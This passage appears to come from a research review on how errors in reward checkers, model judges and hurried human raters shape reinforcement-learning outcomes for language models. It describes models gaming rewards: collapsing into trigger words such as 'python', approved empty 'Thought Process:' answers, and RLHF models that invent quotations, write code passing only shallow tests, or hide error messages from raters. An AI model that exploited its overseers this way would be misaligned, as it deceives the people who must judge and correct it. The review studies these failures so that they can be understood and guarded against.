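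Both experiments flipped whole groups of answers together, which is a mild kind of noise. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Lv and colleagues chose this design because they expected flips of individual answers to do little beyond slowing training. Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm than whole-group flips. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1% with whole-group flips and 86.4% with individual flips, compared with 90.0% with no flips. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, showed a similar difference, though the researchers ran the individual flips only once or twice per model.

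One likely reason is that errors on individual answers disturb training on problems the model has already mastered. If all 16 answers are correct, they get the same score and the model rightly stays as it is. Inverting every score in the group keeps them equal, so the model still doesn't change. But if each answer has a 10% chance of a false penalty, 81% of these groups will contain at least one. When only one answer is penalized, its advantage is −3.87, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

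El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped individual answers and found much larger losses. With 30% missed penalties and 40% false ones, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics was 24.9%, compared with 52.2% after clean training. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points under the same conditions. The largest loss, 30.7 points, was for Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school problems with a J of 0.1. Neither model family was consistently more robust, which counts against the idea that Qwen models simply tolerate noise better.

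Part of these losses may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that the models trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning would show up as lower final accuracy. The setup also had no limit on how far one update could move the policy, and restoring the limit in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. Clean training was not always a good benchmark either. When El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the updates for the known error rates, one noisy Llama-3.2-1B run finished at 71.0%, above the 65.7% from clean rewards.

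A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the harm permanent. The model settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward its starting point, and random errors weaken only the pull of the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of fixed strength, the model settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues also find that the balance depends on J.

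The size of the effect depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts at 20% accuracy, and the overseer again wrongly penalizes 10% of correct answers and misses 30% of wrong ones. Under El Mansouri's formula, with a penalty strength of 1, accuracy settles at 46%, compared with 68% under clean rewards. With a strength of 0.1, it settles above 99% in both cases. The formula assumes that every update finds the best possible balance, so real training will not reach these figures, but a weak penalty alone probably can't account for losses of 20 or 30 points.

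### Improvement from rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness, which is a further problem for claims of robustness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. A random reward has a J of 0, so the model should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, the 2025 AIME competition.

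Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the limit on each update affects some answers more than others, so even random rewards can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this effect is too small to be the cause, and that a model's existing strength at the task matters more.

A third explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems that could not have been in the Qwen model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

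Memorized problems cannot easily explain all the gains, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of logic puzzle that they already handled well, but did not help Llama on mathematics or either model on harder puzzles. This favors the explanation that random rewards help where a model is already strong, and suggests that the combination of model and task matters more than the model family.

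In an experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer for a chosen share of 2,048 training problems. On those problems the checker rejected correct answers and rewarded a common mistake, so J was negative and the rewards were worse than random. Qwen models still did well on new problems when almost all the answers in the key were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, apparently because they had learned the wrong answers.

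If a model can improve under a misleading reward, its improvement under a noisy one is weak evidence that it learned from the correct verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the 72.0% it reached with 40% of rewards flipped, then declined as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. Most of the rise from 5% evidently did not depend on checking the answers. But the model failed to learn when half the rewards were flipped, so not every reward improved it.

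The coding experiment by Rad and colleagues is less open to this objection, because their model gained only 0.6 points when J was 0. The larger gains at higher values of J therefore probably came from the verdicts. However, the experiment used only one small Qwen model on one kind of task, and results from other model families are scarce. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

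## What a learner does with errors that follow a pattern

When errors are random, J is enough to predict whether a learner improves. It isn't enough when the chance of an error depends on the learner's behavior, because training can then push the learner toward behavior that the overseer misjudges.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent can behave in four ways. Each brings some gain from the task, and each flag from the overseer subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, so the average payoff is the gain minus the chance of a flag.

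| Behavior | Task gain | Careful overseer flags | Payoff | Hurried overseer flags | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compliance | 0.5 | 2% | 0.48 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Compliance that looks suspicious | 0.7 | 5% | 0.65 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Disguised violation | 0.8 | 90% | −0.10 | 25% | 0.55 |
| Obvious violation | 0.8 | 98% | −0.18 | 95% | −0.15 |

Under the careful overseer, compliance that looks suspicious pays best. The hurried overseer goes by appearances, and the disguised violation pays best.

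The hurried overseer's average accuracy does not show this. Suppose the four behaviors start at 70%, 20%, 2% and 8% of what the agent does. The overseer then penalizes about 10% of acceptable behavior and misses 19% of violations, which gives a J of about 0.71. That is better than the 0.6 of the referee whose random errors only slowed learning. In 1,000 decisions the hurried overseer makes about 113 mistakes, and only 15 of them are disguised violations it lets through.

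If this overseer made each type of error at the same overall rate but at random, it would flag every kind of compliance about 10% of the time and every kind of violation 81% of the time. The expected reward would then be 0.60 for suspicious-looking compliance and about −0.01 for both kinds of violation, so the agent would learn the right behavior even though the overseer's J was the same.

A developer who checks only early results could also wrongly conclude that training had worked. Suppose each behavior's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Violations first fall from 10% of behavior to about 4%, because the agent gives up the obvious ones, and then rise. Disguised violations overtake plain compliance after about ten times as long as it took to reach the low point.

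### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a general form. Every state s of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

C leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in a few it can turn a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1. One of the paper's examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

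"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent gives up compared with an agent that knows which states are corrupt. If rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, no agent can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible value. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and any true reward it collects in one is reward it misses in the other. The robot in the shower, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for being in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

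That result allows any kind of corruption, which is hardly realistic. Everitt and colleagues therefore also considered an easy world in which the agent can reach every state, can stay in any of them, and has many good states to choose from. If two of 100 states may be corrupt, the agent's regret per step can still reach 0.99 out of a possible 1, because the agent looks for the state with the highest observed reward and in the worst case that state is corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

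Part of the problem is that the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. If the agent could also observe that reward from other states, a majority vote would identify the true value, provided that the number of states it observes from is more than twice the number that can be corrupt. A person who evaluates the shower from the kitchen would provide the same kind of check.

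The agent can also optimize less hard by picking at random among all states above a threshold instead of going to the best-looking one, a method called quantilization. With two corrupt states in 100, this limits the regret to 0.26 in the same easy world.

These worst-case statements show that a low error rate can't guarantee a good outcome, but they don't show how often a real learner finds the states where the reward is wrong.

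### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker can grade these, so the researchers could plant an error in the training reward and still measure each model's true accuracy. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates, each using 64 new problems with four answers per problem.

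Some checkers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained a common formula bracket, or correct answers that lacked it. Others failed to penalize wrong answers in a pattern, by also accepting near misses or any answer that contained a chosen word. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved on the first attempt.

| Checker used in training | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
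|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the bracket | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the bracket | Delay | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
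| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Delay means the model learned more slowly but ended near the clean result. With random errors on half of its correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points below the clean result, and 500 updates may not have been enough for it to catch up. The patterned false penalties did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them.

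In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that interfered with the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, so Egashira and colleagues count this as a delay. But false penalties that follow a pattern can still teach a model strange ways of producing correct answers, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted readable English.

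In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls below the clean result. When the checker accepted near misses, the missed-penalty rate climbed to almost 100% within about 50 updates. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

The models that plateaued may have learned less than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the problems at the setting used in training, but 53.3% when the researchers made its answers less varied, so some of the rise to 64.3% may come from more consistent answers. The plateau still left the model's ability largely intact. Given 16 attempts per problem, the "Certainly" model solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model with the faultless checker and 4.0% for the "python" model.

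Random errors with the same J could not have caused that collapse. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so J never fell below zero.

### Why "python" and "Certainly" ended differently

A model that learned to write "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic as usual, but a model that learned to write "python" wrote a short program it could not run and made up the output.

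Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the one a faultless checker would have given. In the earlier group of eight answers with three correct, each correct answer had an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. A word that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.26, the average of the two, while a word that appears only in two wrong answers has −0.77. A negative value means that the habit behind the trigger usually goes with wrong answers.

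The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To test both, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers, and trained a separate OLMo model with each phrase as the trigger.

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model ended up repeating its instructions, with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but initially appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using that phrase and reached a true reward of 0.89, about the same as with clean training.

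Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were frequent or rare. "To the result" initially appeared in 12.1% of answers and "add the first" in 5.1%, and the corresponding models reached 0.68 and 0.72. As the models learned to add correctly, they used these phrases more often, and the faulty reward then became the main influence on learning.

Competition between correct arithmetic and the trigger as ways of earning the reward would explain this pattern. Early in training, about one in five ordinary answers is correct and earns a reward, while every answer with the trigger earns one. The trigger's advantage shrinks as the arithmetic improves. The learner can come to rely on a frequent trigger before that happens, but a rare trigger that goes with bad arithmetic may disappear before the learner adopts it.

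Results with a less reliable trigger fit this account. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen first headed toward collapse but began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, training was close to ideal. In both cases a correct answer always earned the reward and a wrong one with "python" sometimes didn't, so correct arithmetic still earned more reward on average. When the trigger always works, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model back toward correct arithmetic.

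The starting error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided errors to guess too high or too low.

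The outcome also depended on the learner. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted near misses, it collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, whereas the other two only plateaued. The three outcomes still recurred in OLMo3-32B and in three repeats of the main runs.

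### Errors that nobody planted

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a collapse they found by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched a reference. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's answers were only the words "Thought Process:". The judge rated about 90% of the model's answers correct.

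A capable judge can accept an answer with no content, an error that few people would expect and that a test on ordinary answers would not reveal. When Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty phrases and symbols on language-model judges, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 28.9% of general-knowledge questions, and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct to 73.0%. Larger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones. One possible reason, which the researchers tested only in part, is that a large model solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the answer it is judging.

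Similar failures have occurred with other judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports that 5 of 10 mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. A small model trained against a different judge never learned to exploit that judge's weakness and did not collapse.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to this risk. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on fixed data but easier to exploit in training. The rule-based checkers erred mostly by penalizing correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that work, the reward from a judge that writes out its verdict diverged from true accuracy near update 450, while a judge that only outputs a score remained reliable.

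Models can exploit fixed rules too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models were meant to find the rule behind labeled examples, but a program checked the labels they assigned. Models learned to list the labels one by one, and the training reward and the true reward diverged from about update 250.

In a milder case, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward meant to pick out good answers, but the reward also favored metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The habit also spread to other personalities.

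According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. A good answer can contain a goblin metaphor, just as it can contain "Certainly", which may be why the result was an odd habit and not a collapse. The case also shows that a habit can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, if it gets into the next model's training data.

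### Errors out of the learner's reach

Some patterned errors do little harm because no single habit triggers them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared two ways of training models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. One used the original unit tests, which let some bad programs pass, and the other used stricter tests. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the researchers measured no change in the models' ability on new tasks.

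False rewards were concentrated in the tasks that an audit had marked as leaky before training, where their share was 43.8 points higher than on the other tasks. But a gap in one task's tests is usually of no use on the next task, so a model would have to learn each gap separately. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that training preserved old mistakes instead of teaching new ones. Gupta and Joshi note that the amount of falsely rewarded code did not grow over 800 updates.

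In one model family, only about half of the programs counted as falsely rewarded were wrong, so the leak was smaller than it looked. In the same family, performance on new tasks with leaky tests also improved less after training on leaky tests, though this finding was exploratory.

In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The models rarely learned to hit the range, and the missed-penalty rate mostly stayed below 30%. The rate was higher when the range was wide or lay around 300 tokens, close to the length of a normal answer.

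In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave a model judge eight biases. The learner exploited six of them after 68 to 478 updates, and the biases least related to the task took longest to find. It did not exploit the other two during the experiment, though it might have in a longer run.

Errors that a learner cannot exploit can still reduce its accuracy. When researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The model could not choose which questions had wrong reference answers, so it had nothing to exploit. Its accuracy still fell steadily as the share of replaced answers grew, much as it would with random errors, but a standard correction for random errors failed even when the researchers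 supplied the true error rate.

### Teachers who err on hard comparisons

People who compare two pieces of behavior make most of their mistakes when the two are hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied how such errors affect what simulated robots learn. As in RLHF, the robots trained on a reward model, which was built from a teacher's choices between short clips. They call patterned errors in this setting "feature-dependent noise."

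Their teacher was a program with access to the true reward, so they could choose exactly which comparisons it got wrong. The robots learned with RIME, a method that filters out comparisons in which the teacher's choice clashes with the reward model's prediction. This table shows the average final score (higher is better) when 30% of the comparisons were wrong.

| Comparisons the teacher gets wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
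|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mix of the two patterns | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more harm than random errors for two of the three robots. With five runs per condition and standard deviations between 83 and 228, many of these differences could be due to chance. The results were clearest for HalfCheetah with 40% of comparisons wrong. Its average score was 309 with random errors, 2 when the errors fell on clips that the reward model scored almost equally, and about 0 with the mix.

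Errors on similar clips can be mild, because a wrong choice between two clips that deserve nearly the same reward barely changes the reward model. Errors where the reward model is unsure are harder to filter out, because they don't contradict a firm prediction. RIME's filter was designed for random errors, and some rival methods without a filter often did better. RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped.

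Li and colleagues also used image-reading models as teachers. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small Qwen model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, barely better than chance. If those errors had been random and evenly split, J would have been 0.08. Yet the agent that learned from this teacher scored −201, against −2,237 for one whose teacher made random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked alike.

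The same teacher did not help in a robot soccer task, where it got 46.3% of comparisons wrong. Even the largest model got 29.6% wrong, and no agent solved the task. The ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, so two images could look alike but differ in ways that mattered for the task.

A hurried human teacher could make either kind of mistake. Choosing the slightly worse of two almost equally good answers would do little harm. But if haste makes the teacher overlook a small but important detail, as in the disguised violation, the error rate may understate the damage. The scripted teachers had no deadline, so the experiments can't show which kind of mistake haste makes more common.

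### Structure against rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an overseer's errors matters more than their rate. In their view, the structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how large the loss is in each case.

The best evidence for this comes from cases where the error rate alone would have suggested the wrong outcome. The one-sided arithmetic checker made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided one but did more harm. A robot learned to balance a pole from the small image model's feedback, even though that feedback was wrong almost half the time. Corrupted-reward theory predicts such cases, and the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" shows that they also arise by accident.

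The evidence covers a narrow range. The studies relied heavily on Qwen models, few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and patterned errors from Egashira and colleagues, who used planted errors on one kind of arithmetic problem. Several other central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. No study in the survey trained agents on long, multi-step tasks, where a checker could miss far more.

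The error rate also matters. When the "python" trigger worked half the time instead of always, the model learned almost normally instead of collapsing. In another study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy therefore helps predict the outcome, although it can't rule out a collapse.

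Calling an error "exploitable" also comes close to describing the outcome, because researchers usually have to train a learner to find out whether it can exploit the error. Conditional advantage and initial frequency are more useful because a developer can estimate both before training, but only for a trigger that somebody has already thought of. For example, nobody had thought to test a judge on "Thought Process:" before a model found it.

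A low error rate before training is weak evidence of safety, since the learner may move toward the few cases that the overseer gets wrong. Whether it does depends on the learner, the task and the length of training, and the studies so far cover too few of each for anyone to predict what a new system will do.

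## Training on the judgments of people with limited time

In the arithmetic and "Thought Process:" cases, models learned to exploit overseers that were programs and other models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF also makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct when they have only a few minutes to judge each one.

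The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for competition problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. For each task, people judged work on 250 questions from the model as it was before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

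Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelance site Upwork to judge the arguments. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could run them on inputs of their own. After a trial, the researchers dropped ten other people from each task for cheating, carelessness or low accuracy.

Raters had 3 minutes to judge an argument and 10 minutes to judge a program. They earned $3 for a correct judgment of an argument and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong judgment to $9 for a fully confident correct one.

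Reading a whole passage in three minutes would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times normal. The raters used the full three minutes, so the limit probably constrained them. When judging programs, they used about nine of the ten minutes allowed.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests.

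| Reward in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Missed-penalty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. The missed-penalty rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after training, so a few gullible raters can't explain it either.

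With the first reward, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so raters ended up doing worse than a coin flip. J was roughly one minus twice the error rate, because about half of the model's answers were correct. Some of the raters' errors only reflected uncertainty, since Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it argued for one answer throughout. Before training, it sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, and raters noticed the switch.

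After training, the programming model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs often failed the first one. One of the trained model's faulty programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program for the same problem. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and avoided the kinds of mistakes that raters looked for first, so raters had to rely more on their own tests.

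### How much of this was haste

Every rater who judged the model's arguments in the experiment had a time limit. People with unlimited time had set the answer key for the passages, so the questions were answerable, but we can't tell how many of the missed penalties the raters would have applied with more time.

The first reward model's training data came from people whom earlier researchers had told to do their best, with no time limit. The missed-penalty rate still rose by 24 points, so hurried ratings in training can't have caused that increase.

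The programming reward is closer to a hurried check, although no person gave it. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated this by using the two tests that the untrained model's programs passed most often. Verdicts from those two tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for verdicts from the full set of tests. Raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. A busy person might well try two easy inputs and stop, but the researchers did not check whether raters would write harder tests given an hour.

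They also trained models with a reward for fully correct work. Correctness then rose, and raters' missed-penalty rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards. For programs, this compares a quick check with a thorough one on the same problems. The comparison is the study's best evidence that training with a shallow check leads a model to produce work that only looks right.

The question-answering results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training,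 the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as it had in the original setup. They tested only one of the three rewards this way and did not repeat the human ratings, so people might still have approved more of the newer model's remaining mistakes.

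In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the criticism, Wen and colleagues argued that the missing passages were realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. But a person with three minutes can at least search for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The question-answering results are therefore better evidence about an overseer who can't check at all than about one who checks quickly.

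This criticism applies less to the programming result. The training code did truncate about a third of the problem descriptions and limit programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. They did not retrain that model.

There is little evidence on newer models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with human raters, on a model from 2025 or 2026.

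### Rewarding what the rater can see

An overseer who never sees the passage is an extreme case of a problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed mathematically. Their rater sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the behavior that seems better on average. If training treats those preferences as if the rater had seen everything, the value it learns for a course of action s is:

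learned value(s) = Σ P(s′ | what the rater saw) × true value(s′)

The sum runs over every course of action s′ that could have produced what the rater saw, and P is the probability the rater assigns to each. The rater overestimates the behavior when the sum is higher than the behavior's true value and underestimates it when the sum is lower. If behavior is simply acceptable or unacceptable, overestimating means failing to penalize unacceptable behavior, and underestimating means penalizing acceptable behavior.

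In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to add the NumPy package. The rater sees only a log. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. By default, the log records failures but not successes, so no message means either that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The agent can also turn on a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes it, so using it lowers the reward by 1.

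Suppose the installation works 80% of the time. If the rater sees a silent log and thinks there is a 40% chance that NumPy is installed, the rater values the log at 0.4 × 5 = 2. A quiet attempt earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 on average. The table compares this rater with a more trusting one.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to a rater who believes silence means success 40% of the time | Value to a rater who believes it 70% of the time |
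|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Stops without trying | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The quiet attempt is best for the user, but neither rater's preferences lead to it. The doubtful rater teaches the agent to produce the unwanted log, and the trusting rater teaches it to do nothing and get credit for work it never did. Lang and colleagues call the showy effort "overjustification" and the undeserved credit "deceptive inflating". They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, any behavior training arrives at that falls short of the best must show at least one of these faults compared with the best behavior.

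In another example, the agent can suppress error messages. A visible failure costs 5 and a hidden one costs 5 + r, where r is the extra harm of not knowing about it. If the rater sees no message and suspects a hidden failure with probability p, silence has a value of −p(5 + r). Hiding the failure therefore pays whenever:

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is also 5, a visible failure scores better only when the rater suspects a hidden failure more than half the time. But an agent that rightly stops without trying will also look to such a rater as if it has hidden something. Training then favors a visible attempt, even one that will probably fail.

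A time limit, like a missing log, can force a rater to guess. A rater with time to check only three of an answer's ten claims must guess about the other seven. If a confident tone or a precise statistic makes that guess more favorable, training rewards the tone or the statistic whether or not the claims are true. This matches what Wen and colleagues saw in the arguments.

The comparison is imperfect because a hurried rater can choose which claims to check, whereas the theory's rater has no control over the log. A hurried rater may also misread even the claims they check, while the theory's rater makes good use of whatever the log contains. More time would solve the hurried rater's problem, but it would not show the theory's rater an error message that the agent had suppressed.

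Lang and colleagues also show that a developer who knows what raters saw, and what they believed about what they didn't see, can sometimes recover the true values. This works in the NumPy example, but when the agent can hide errors, even unlimited comparisons leave the values uncertain. The developer would also have to learn what raters believe, which is difficult.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities could change which behavior they preferred. For example, a short route along a cliff is better only if the car will stay on the road. Raters without time to find out what the agent can do may rely more on such assumptions.

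### Giving people less time

Several experiments have limited the time people had to make decisions with AI advice. The participants were using the advice rather than rating it for training, but like raters, they had to decide whether to accept a model's output.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following a set of rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation before they answered, and others answered on their own first. The experiment had 316 participants, and half of the design added a countdown to each puzzle. With the countdown, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and accepted more wrong advice than people in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without the countdown.

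An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. People changed their behavior when the countdown first appeared and kept behaving much the same way after it was removed. If raters react similarly, relaxing a tight deadline may not immediately undo the habits they formed under it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of what appear to be the same data, measured the experts' reliance on the AI on a scale from 0 (ignored its estimate) to 1 (adopted it). Average reliance rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one.

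Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. The time limit did not make this more common, but when it happened under time pressure, the final estimates were further from the truth. The advice still improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm from hurrying, so relying more on a good adviser can be sensible. The danger is greater for an overseer because the advice comes from the output being judged.

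A limit of 30 seconds per task did clearer harm in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). People became less likely to adopt good advice when their own answer was wrong and less likely to reject bad advice when their own answer was right, and their overall accuracy fell. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, whereas people in the pathology experiment could have relied on the AI more because they lowered their standard for accepting its estimate.

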